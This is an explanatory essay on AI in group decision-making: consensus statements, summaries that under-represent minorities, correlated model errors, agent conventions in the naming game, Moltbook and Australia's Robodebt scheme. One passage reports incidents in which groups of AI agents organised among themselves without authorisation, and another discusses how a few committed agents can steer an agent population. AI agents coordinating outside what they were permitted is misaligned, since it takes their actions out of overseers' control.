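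In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. When many separate groups move in the same direction, the model may have influenced them. The researchers tested whether groups that received more statements on one side moved further towards that side, and found no clear relationship. That is reassuring, but only someone with data from many groups can run the test. A member who felt more sympathetic to asylum seekers afterwards couldn't have told whether another member's argument or the model's wording had changed her view.

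### Who can block a statement?

Chooi and colleagues object that the minority's weight is only an average, while the voting rule favours majorities in every group. A hypothetical vote on four finalists shows how the rule does this.

| Members | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | A | B | C | D |
| Two members | B | C | D | A |

Three of the five members prefer A to every other statement, so A wins under the Schulze method. But the other two think A is the worst statement on the list, so it would be odd to call it the group's common ground.

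The paper recommends a standard from the economist Hervé Moulin, the *proportional veto core*. Under this standard, a coalition can block a statement if the share of all statements that every member prefers to it is larger than the share of voters outside the coalition. The two dissenters can block A because they prefer three of the four statements to it (75 per cent), and 60 per cent of the voters are outside their coalition. The other three members cannot block B because they prefer only A to it (25 per cent), and 40 per cent of the voters are outside their coalition. All five members prefer B to C and D, so together they can block both, which leaves only B.

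A member could check this guarantee by hand if she had everyone's rankings. However, it covers only the statements on the list, and a language model could have written countless others. Chooi and colleagues prove that the guarantee can extend to all of them with a margin of error ε. The number of drafts needed grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the margin takes about four times as many. But a coalition's power to block would still depend on how often the model drafts statements the coalition prefers, so members would have to trust whoever chose the model.

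### Hundreds of opinions at once

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five, though they expect the method to work for hundreds. Public consultations are usually much larger, and the organisers often want a summary rather than a joint statement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that AI summaries under-represent minority stances. It introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for measuring the problem, which contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, tariffs and refugee policy.

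To find out what counts as good representation, the researchers asked another 4,500 people to write their opinions and then rate how well a summary reflected them. They used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. A summary's *representativeness* is the average predicted rating across all the opinions that went into it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18 language models.

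DeliberationJudge's scores match people's own ratings only roughly, with a correlation of about 0.48, though the best general-purpose language model in the comparison reached only about 0.20. DeliberationJudge is useful for comparing thousands of summaries, but the cleaner would not need it. She could read the council's four pages and check whether they mentioned night workers, if the council published them before the vote.

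The researchers defined minorities in two ways. First, for each of two questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes got lower representativeness scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. Second, the researchers used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Over all ten questions, these scored about 0.036 lower than other opinions, while randomly chosen opinions differed from the rest by only about 0.001.

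The gap of 0.036 is modest, equivalent to about three tenths of a point on the five-point scale people used for their ratings. But it appeared with all 18 models, so an organiser could not have avoided it by choosing another of them.

There was little overlap between the participants who felt alone in their opinion and those whose opinions were rare. People who felt alone had often written something quite common. Participants therefore can't reliably tell from feeling unusual whether a summary is likely to leave them out.

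These findings are compatible with the Habermas Machine's results, because its designers had trained it for the task and its groups were smaller. A minority in a group of five is at least a fifth of the group, whereas a rare opinion among 300 people may belong to only one of them. The DeliberationBank models' scores also improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but more opinions than that brought little further improvement.

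The order of the opinions seems to matter less than the "lost in the middle" problem would suggest. The paper's introduction lists order bias among the weaknesses it identified. But when two models summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions in the paper's own test, an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. The cleaner would probably have gained nothing by sending her comment earlier, although the test covered only two models.

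Governments have been keen to use language models in this way. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, observed that ministers had promoted the idea more than researchers had and that few results had appeared. They added that civil servants probably lose information and introduce bias when they read so much text themselves. The UK government has since released figures for its sorting tool, Consult, which agreed with human reviewers at least as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. If missed labels and wrongly assigned labels were equally common on the Scottish responses, Consult missed about one in four of the labels that reviewers chose, and reviewers would have rejected about one in four of the labels it assigned.

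A theme label is easier to check than a summary. If a department sent people the labels it had given their responses, they could see in a few seconds whether any were wrong, and the department would learn about errors that don't show up in its average score. But people still couldn't tell from a correct label whether the theme had affected the decision.

### Endorsing a statement without reasoning together

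Some critics think voting on statements misses the point of deliberation. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. As summarised by Zaghouani (2026) in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may get in the way of people working out their views with one another. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine gives people a secondary role.

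Flechtner (2026) makes the objection more precise in *The Deliberative Deficit*, arguing that a model may find wording that five people can accept for five unrelated reasons. Their rankings would show that the wording was acceptable to them, but not whether anyone had considered anyone else's reasons. The group would be like the court in the previous section, which reached a verdict without any reason that a majority of its judges shared.

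Political scientists can measure the difference with the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a discussion, each member rates a list of considerations and ranks a few policies. For each pair of members, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings (c) and between their rankings (p). The pair's score is 1 − 2|c − p|, and the group's score is the average over all pairs.

Two people who disagree about the considerations and the policies to the same degree, with both correlations at −0.5, score a perfect 1, because their conclusions differ as much as their reasons do. Two people who want almost the same policies (p = 0.9) but share almost no reasons (c = 0.1) score −0.6. If the Habermas Machine only finds agreeable wording, its groups should look more like the second pair. Flechtner does not claim that they do. He calls the published result underdetermined and suggests using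 the index to settle the question.

In the system's defence, its members write the opinions, rank the statements and criticise the winner, and their criticisms change the result, on average in the minority's favour. In two thirds of rounds, members said the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. Tessler and colleagues also found signs of similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the objection may apply to any mediator who talks to each side separately.

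This reply shows that members had influence, but Flechtner's doubt is about how they came to agree, which the votes cannot show. Members reported no change of view in 60 per cent of rounds, and Tessler and colleagues accept that some may endorse a statement they don't fully share because they think the process was fair. How much this matters depends on what the statement is for. A council that wants a text most residents would accept may need only their endorsement, but it should not then claim that they reached it by reasoning together.

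Zaghouani proposes a system that would let members trace their influence by recording which contributions probably led to each clause of a statement. It would test these links by removing a contribution and generating the clause again. If the clause about night buses disappears whenever the cleaner's comment is removed, her comment probably produced it. Members could also challenge a clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round. The proposal is a design without test results, and language models vary their wording between runs, so a single regeneration would prove little. Unlike an average, though, the system would at least give a member evidence about her own contribution.

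### Sending an AI agent instead

Even the Habermas Machine takes up people's time, so some researchers want AI agents to take part for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that does this. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It periodically looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. There it writes an opinion on her behalf, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed, and may add one of its own. The site picks the winning statement with the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever something changes. The user may not know that her agent has taken part.

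In principle, she can check far more than a member of a Habermas Machine group can. She can read and edit the agent's notes, its opinions, its rankings and any statement it has written. Every week the site emails her about the agent's recent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

Few people used these powers. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but there is no way to tell from the site which users approved and which never looked.

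Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, so the similarity may come from a tendency that many language models share, which could also cause correlated errors. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

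The similarity is what one would expect if the models were filling gaps in their notes with their own usual answers, although similar opinions are not necessarily false, and only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews. Correcting an agent is also difficult. If a user edits the notes, the agent's future opinions will change, but she must find and revise each opinion it has already submitted, which takes more work the more active the agent has been.

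Flechtner's experiments give another reason for caution. In 1,980 runs, five AI agents answered survey questions on topics from real citizens' assemblies, and in two thirds of the runs they also discussed the topic. The agents were about as respectful and as ready to give reasons as people. But their starting opinions were about a third as varied as those of the human participants. Even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their scores on the Deliberative Reason Index rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people.

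In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints drawn from real participants' survey answers. Their opinions started out more varied than people's, but discussion still did not improve their scores. These agents had not interviewed anyone, so the experiments do not show how well a Habermolt agent represents its user. But they suggest that a polite, well-argued discussion between agents is poor evidence that the discussion had the same effect it would have had among people.

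Lazar and Manuali would object even to a perfectly accurate agent. They think some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and that people should not automate them. For example, if an agent votes exactly as its user would, she still has not heard anyone else's argument.

### Accepting a decision that went against you

People who lose a vote have the strongest reason to check how it was run. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result as fair *losers' consent*. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues studied whether AI could increase this consent by letting the losers hear from other participants.

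Researchers recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals, one of which was a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Independently of this, about half of all participants saw a display in which small figures stood for the people interviewed. A language model had placed each figure according to how strongly it predicted that the person would support the proposal. These predictions matched people's stated positions 82 per cent of the time. Participants could click on a figure to hear that person talk about relevant experiences. Those who had done the interview could also find their own figure and say if they disagreed with where it had been placed.

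Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them. Among people who had not done the interview, those who saw the display trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood the decision better (by 0.77). There was weaker evidence that they were more willing to abide by it. The display seems to have made losing more acceptable to them, though their opinions on the policies hardly changed.

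Among people who had done the interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, much less than among those who had not. The interview made people feel more heard, but Fulay and colleagues suggest that it may also have made them feel more invested, so they reacted more strongly to losing.

The decisions were simulated. To ensure everyone lost, the researchers chose in advance which figures each person would see, so that the average predicted support matched the result they were about to announce. Someone who favoured the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse. This was a sensible way to study people on the losing side, but it means that participants came to feel they understood a decision that no group had made.

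One participant suspected that the percentages were not real but was reassured by hearing a recording of their own interview. That recording and the other voices were genuine. The participant could check that their own words were included, but could not check which people the researchers had left out.

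## Can AI produce group outcomes that nobody chose or can see?

In the staged minimum-wage vote, researchers chose what each participant would see. AI can also change a collective decision when nobody is trying to change it and officials count every vote correctly. Many people may ask the same model for advice and so make the same mistakes. AI agents may also interact so often that they settle on a shared habit none of their owners chose.

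### A jury of 101

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the *jury theorem*, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. The theorem assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each member has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right. It also assumes that the members' errors are independent, so one member being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty. For an odd number of members n, the chance is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n.

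Suppose the town with the £2 million to save recruits a panel of 101 residents and asks it questions of fact, such as whether ending the evening buses would save as much as the council expects. (The theorem doesn't apply to whether the saving would be worth it, since that question may have no correct answer.) Each resident is right 60 per cent of the time. On a typical question about 61 residents vote correctly, and that number rarely falls below 51, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

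The residents now get an AI adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each resident follows it on a random half of the questions and uses their own judgement on the rest. Each is now right 70 per cent of the time, halfway between their own 60 per cent and the adviser's 80. But the majority is right only about 80 per cent of the time.

When the adviser is right, about 80 per cent of the residents vote correctly, and the majority is almost certain to be right. When the adviser is wrong, the half who follow it are all wrong, and 60 per cent of the other half are right. Only 30 per cent of the panel then votes correctly, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The panel's decision therefore almost always matches the adviser's, and the other 100 people add practically nothing to its accuracy.

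| How often residents follow the adviser | Each resident is right | Majority is right when the adviser is wrong | Majority is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| One time in ten | 62% | 79% | 96% |
| One time in six | 63% | 50% | 90% |
| One time in four | 65% | 16% | 83% |
| Half the time | 70% | Almost never | 80% |

If residents follow the adviser a fraction f of the time, the share who vote correctly when the adviser is wrong is 0.6 × (1 − f). This share falls below one half once residents follow the adviser more than one time in six (f > 1/6). People could easily follow it that often and still think they were making up their own minds.

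The loss disappears if the adviser is as accurate as the panel's majority, which is a much higher standard than being as accurate as one resident. With an adviser that is right 99 per cent of the time, the same panel would be right about 99 per cent of the time, slightly more than without it. Small groups are less accurate to begin with, so they can gain even from the weaker adviser. The town's nine councillors, if each were right 60 per cent of the time, would answer 73 per cent of questions correctly by themselves and 80 per cent with that adviser. Adding people to the panel doesn't prevent the loss. A panel of 1,001 would hardly ever be wrong on its own, but would be right only 80 per cent of the time if its members followed the weaker adviser on half the questions.

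### What a member's own record shows

A resident who keeps careful notes will find that she used to be right 60 per cent of the time and is now right 70 per cent. Her notes are accurate, and they give her a reason to follow the adviser even more often. But the panel's loss depends on whether her remaining mistakes fall on the same questions as everyone else's, and she can't learn that from her notes.

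Comparing answers with a neighbour would hardly help anyone notice the shared adviser's effect. Two people who are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently, would both be wrong on 9 questions in every 100. With the shared adviser, they would both be wrong on 13. They could easily attribute the four extra shared mistakes to chance, but the same small tendency to be wrong together is enough to ruin the accuracy of a majority vote among 101 people.

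The size of the majority is misleading too. Without the adviser, a typical correct majority has about 61 votes. When the adviser is wrong, about 71 residents vote for the wrong answer. A councillor who takes a wide margin as a sign of reliability would trust the panel's mistakes more than she used to trust its correct answers.

Someone could notice the decline by recording the majority's verdicts and later comparing them with the right answers. In politics, people often never learn them. The council will find out how much it saves by ending the buses, but not how much it would have saved by closing the library.

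### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using different AI advisers may not fully solve this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. It looked only at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong, and measured how often they picked the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

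Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. One pair from two companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time. As models improve, changing supplier may therefore offer less protection against the mistakes that remain.

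Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and may attract any capable test-taker. A majority vote still fails when most voters make the same mistake, whatever the reason.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on an actual vote. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weak models might have lowered the vote's accuracy, but they can't fully explain the result, because 15 models with independent errors would have produced a correct majority on about 95 per cent of questions even if each was right only 70 per cent of the time.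 At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

The same weakness affects systems in which AI checks AI. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. The Department for Transport's tool, which attaches a theme to a response only if most of its language models agree, could also let shared mistakes through.

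Forecasting provides a test closer to public decisions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research.

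The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had not copied each other and shared no misconception. Part of the 0.77 correlation must reflect events that would have surprised anyone. Still, all three models tended to overestimate the probability that events would happen, and a user who averaged their forecasts would have kept that bias.

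Shared errors among models harm a human vote only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open on Metaculus both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its second reading came only about two months after the launch. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models in the study, so they had little reason to defer to them, whereas the residents in the example are worse than their adviser and would have good reason to defer.

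### Twenty employers with one opinion

Institutions, like individuals, can share an AI adviser. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank 60 real résumés. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20 per cent got none. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75 per cent would get none.

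An applicant with 20 rejections will probably conclude that 20 employers thought poorly of her, but she can't tell whether they did or whether one opinion was repeated 20 times. The employers can't tell either, because each has only its own ranking, and each may have chosen a sensible model. Some of these rejections would be deserved, because a few people suit no job of that kind, and the simulation's count doesn't separate those people from the rest.

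A shared model saves employers time, and it also benefits some applicants. In a second simulation, 30 employers each had one vacancy and made offers until they filled it, so sharing a model changed who got jobs but not how many people did. Applicants who found work got employers they liked better when employers shared a model, because the highest-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose. People who were able to send out many applications also had less of an advantage. Applying to 30 employers rather than one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

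Employers as a group hired the strongest applicants less often when they all relied on one randomly chosen model. They did best when they divided five recent models among themselves, one from each of five companies, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models. The models' accuracy made up for the lost variety, much as the 99 per cent adviser's accuracy did for the panel.

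These simulations used real résumés but invented employers. They still show that the harm depends on what happens after the ranking. An employer that has to fill a vacancy will eventually look further down the list. A council that grants or refuses a permit has no vacancy to fill, so nothing would make it reconsider someone the model had ranked low.

### Agents that settle on a letter

People who use the same AI adviser get similar answers even if they never meet. AI agents can also become alike by interacting. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents in an electricity market might follow one another or keep prices high without agreeing to. These scenarios are hypothetical, but there is experimental evidence for a simpler case.

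Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play the *naming game*, which researchers had already used to study how people come to share a word. The standard version has 24 agents, all running on the same model. A program repeatedly picks two at random and asks each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. The only history each agent has is a record of its last five encounters. Its instructions describe a game between two players and never mention a group, so no agent has the goal of reaching agreement across the group.

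The whole group still ended up using a single letter with all four models in the experiment, and with three of them this took no more than about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter. As with Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods, the result came from many small adjustments that had nothing to do with the group as a whole.

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, although any letter would have served equally well. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and tested agents that had no history. These agents chose each letter about half the time, yet with two of the models, the group settled on M in all 40 runs.

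This happened because of how agents respond to their own history. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. That rule favours neither letter, and after one encounter the agents were still evenly split. But after two mismatches in a row, agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third encounter, agents chose M about 56 per cent of the time. Others then met M more often, matched on it more often and kept it, until nobody used Q.

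So the bias was already present in how a single agent reacted to certain sequences of events. Testing the agent's first choice could not reveal it, and neither could reading the agents' exchanges. The agents exchanged single letters of the alphabet, and no individual exchange looked odd. This differs from Horvitz and West's worry that agents will drift into language people can't follow.

### Overturning a convention

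Ashery and colleagues then tried to dislodge a convention. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only one letter, and added *committed* agents that always played the other letter. If there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent of the group. For AI agents, it depended heavily on the model and on which letter the group was using. The paper's 2024 preprint gives the counts.

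| Model | Lone agents that chose M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

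With Llama 3, a single stubborn agent in a group of 48 (2 per cent) could move the group from Q to M. That result rests on only three runs, in which agents also had a shorter memory than in the other runs. With Llama 3.1, a group that started on Q abandoned it without any stubborn agents. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, were about as hard to move from one letter as from the other, which fits their weaker preference. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as their 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time, so they may have had no collective bias between these letters.

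A minority that can move a group might be hostile, or it might just be a few agents whose owner has not updated them. Anyone who wanted to steer a population of agents would need to control far fewer of them in some cases than in others, and the owners of the rest would not know which case they were in. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the number required also varies with the size of the population, so a company can't assume that a number measured in a small trial will hold for a large system.

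### From letters to loaded words

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), tested four models on eleven pairs of words, many of which, unlike letters of the alphabet, have social meaning. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. Single agents running on Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, yet groups on two models settled on "her" and groups on the other two settled on "his". The agents were only trying to match each other's words, so the results don't show how they would treat people.

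Larger groups were more predictable. In small groups an early run of luck could decide the result, but above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues could calculate the result for very large groups because they had recorded how likely an agent was to choose each word after every possible history. Someone with those probabilities can therefore predict an outcome that testing one agent at a time would not reveal. This goes further than Hayek's pattern knowledge because it predicts the particular result as well as the kind. The method worked for agents with short memories choosing between two words, but agents that negotiate contracts or sort complaints have far too many possible histories for anyone to list.

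Agents that can see the whole group's opinions may behave differently from agents that meet in pairs. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority's pull and an agent's own bias affected its choice in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the majority's pull stayed the same or rose slightly, while the agent's own bias tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore be somewhat more likely to keep a bad collective opinion, and improving each agent individually would have less effect on what a large group does.

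### Did the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the agents in the naming game invented anything. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. The models' training data probably included writing about such games, so the models may have been reproducing what researchers had already written. Barrie and Törnberg add that a rule in the simulation's code favours words that have already matched, which makes convergence unsurprising.

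In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues report that models asked whether they were facing one player or a population always answered one player. They also argue that an agent that locked in its first successful letter would make general agreement harder, since different pairs succeed with different letters, and that an agent following a memorised script should have ignored the committed minority.

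The critics have a good case against treating the experiment as a model of how human societies form. Their case against its most surprising finding is weaker, because knowing that players should coordinate gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. Their objection also matters less for collective decisions than for social science, because even if agents reached a convention by recalling a textbook, their owners would not have chosen it.

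The experiment's simplicity is a more serious limit. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that no true society of AI agents exists yet. In their view, such a society would need a large population of autonomous agents that have their own objectives and shared rules and interact over a long period. They note that the agents in the naming game were otherwise identical and had only two conventions to choose between. The tests with committed minorities did have only two conventions, but other runs offered more letters.

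### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post, is closer in scale to what Lee and colleagues describe. It had more than two million registered agents when Li, Li and Zhou studied it in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). They found that taking part mostly did not change the agents in the way that living in a society changes people.

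Li and colleagues first tested whether agents learned from approval. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether the next ten posts were closer in meaning to the successful ones. On average they were no closer, and shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same results. They then compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's writing did not become more like the post it had commented on.

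No lasting leaders appeared either. A few agents attracted a lot of attention each day, but they changed from day to day. When the researchers posted questions asking who the influential members were, the agents didn't agree, and some named accounts or posts that didn't exist. The site's average content stabilized within days, while individual posts remained varied.

Key differences between the two settings could explain why this result seems to contradict the naming game. Agents in the naming game are rewarded for matching and see the result of every recent encounter, whereas Moltbook's agents could ignore one another without penalty. A market, a shared filing system or a negotiation between a council's agent and a supplier's is more like the naming game, because agents must coordinate to get the job done. Li and colleagues also measured the meaning of whole posts, a method that could easily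 miss a small convention such as a preferred label.

Moltbook is therefore good evidence that contact alone doesn't make agents conform, even on a very large scale, but it doesn't show that they stay independent when they have something to gain from acting together. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) examines two incidents from 2026 in which groups of OpenAI's agents, deployed for unrelated tasks, organised among themselves without authorisation.

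The varied posts on Moltbook don't rule out shared mistakes either. Agents can write about many subjects and still give the same wrong answer to the same question, particularly if they run on a few similar models. To find out whether they do, someone would have to ask many of them the same questions and compare the answers, as Kim and colleagues did with the leaderboards.

Researchers could at least study Moltbook because its posts are public. Suppose a town's residents, bus company and council all used agents to handle complaints. Over time, the agents came to file every message about night shifts under "transport, general" because that label had caused no mismatches. The official would see that all three systems agreed and would probably take this as a sign that the label was right. To find out that it was wrong, she would need the records from all three systems, including two sets that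 belong to other people.

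## How were harmful automated government decisions discovered and stopped?

The official in that example would need records from two other organisations to discover that a label was wrong. By contrast, the governments of Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Arkansas held the records of their own automated systems, and many of the people those systems harmed could tell that something was wrong. The harm still went on for more than four years in Australia and about ten in the Netherlands.

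### An income nobody earned

Australian law bases many welfare payments on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt to look for past overpayments. The judge Beach (2026) describes its method, *income averaging*, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported at the time. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the government demanded money.

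A hypothetical student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefit for the other half, when she had no work. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and assumes she earned A$500 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, she appears to have been overpaid A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$2,275 in all. A 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to about A$2,500, although she owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed to this mistake because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

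The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures appear in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The A$1.7 billion that the government hoped to save over five years from a wider package of welfare measures is a separate figure. The class action had about 648,000 members because it also included people whose debts officials had worked out from payslips and bank statements.

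Australia had compared tax and welfare records for years, but a mismatch used to be only the start of an investigation. According to a later public inquiry's overview, largely reproduced in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officials picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, and from September 2016 the government sent 20,000 notices a week.

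The student would have learned little from these letters. The first contained her employer's name, her earnings for the year and a request to confirm them. Nobody warned her that if she confirmed the total, which was correct, the system would then average it. Officials had left their compliance division's phone number off the letter to make people respond online. The debt notice did not explain the sum. Unlike the cleaner in the invented town, she knew what the system had done to her, but she could not tell how it had calculated the debt.

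If the notice had set out the whole calculation, the student would have seen the mistake at once. But she would still have had to prove it, perhaps with five-year-old payslips that the department's own website had told people to keep for six months. Averaging can be done on a pocket calculator, and the officials who designed the scheme understood it, so making the system easier to understand would not have solved the problem. The student needed the government to prove its claim and to reveal that its own lawyers had doubts about it.

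### Five years of warnings

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it. The inquiry's findings show how many people learned of the fault before the scheme ended.

| When | Who raised the problem | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the law | Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 on a proposal that did not mention averaging |
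| December 2016 to January 2017 | Newspapers reported debts that were plainly wrong, and a national welfare body wrote to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal | Officials misled him, and ministers then cited his report as proof that it was |
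| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members had cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them | Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice concluded that the law did not permit averaging | Social Services never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it two months later |

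When the Ombudsman asked about the legal basis for averaging, Social Services first sent him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, the department gave him the 2014 warning, with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that one official intentionally misled him, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. The Commission cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to prosecute the two officials.

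The tribunal could cancel a debt, but it did not publish decisions at its lower level, so one person's successful challenge did little to help the next. *Contestation* means challenging a decision before someone who has the power to change it. In these cases, it worked for the individuals who tried it but did not change the system.

Human Services tried the same approach in the Federal Court. In 2019 it recalculated one woman's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the government's solicitors also suggested asking for the Solicitor-General's opinion, which led the government to settle a second case. On 19 November 2019, almost three years after newspapers had reported many examples, a minister announced that the government would no longer claim debts on the basis of averaging alone.

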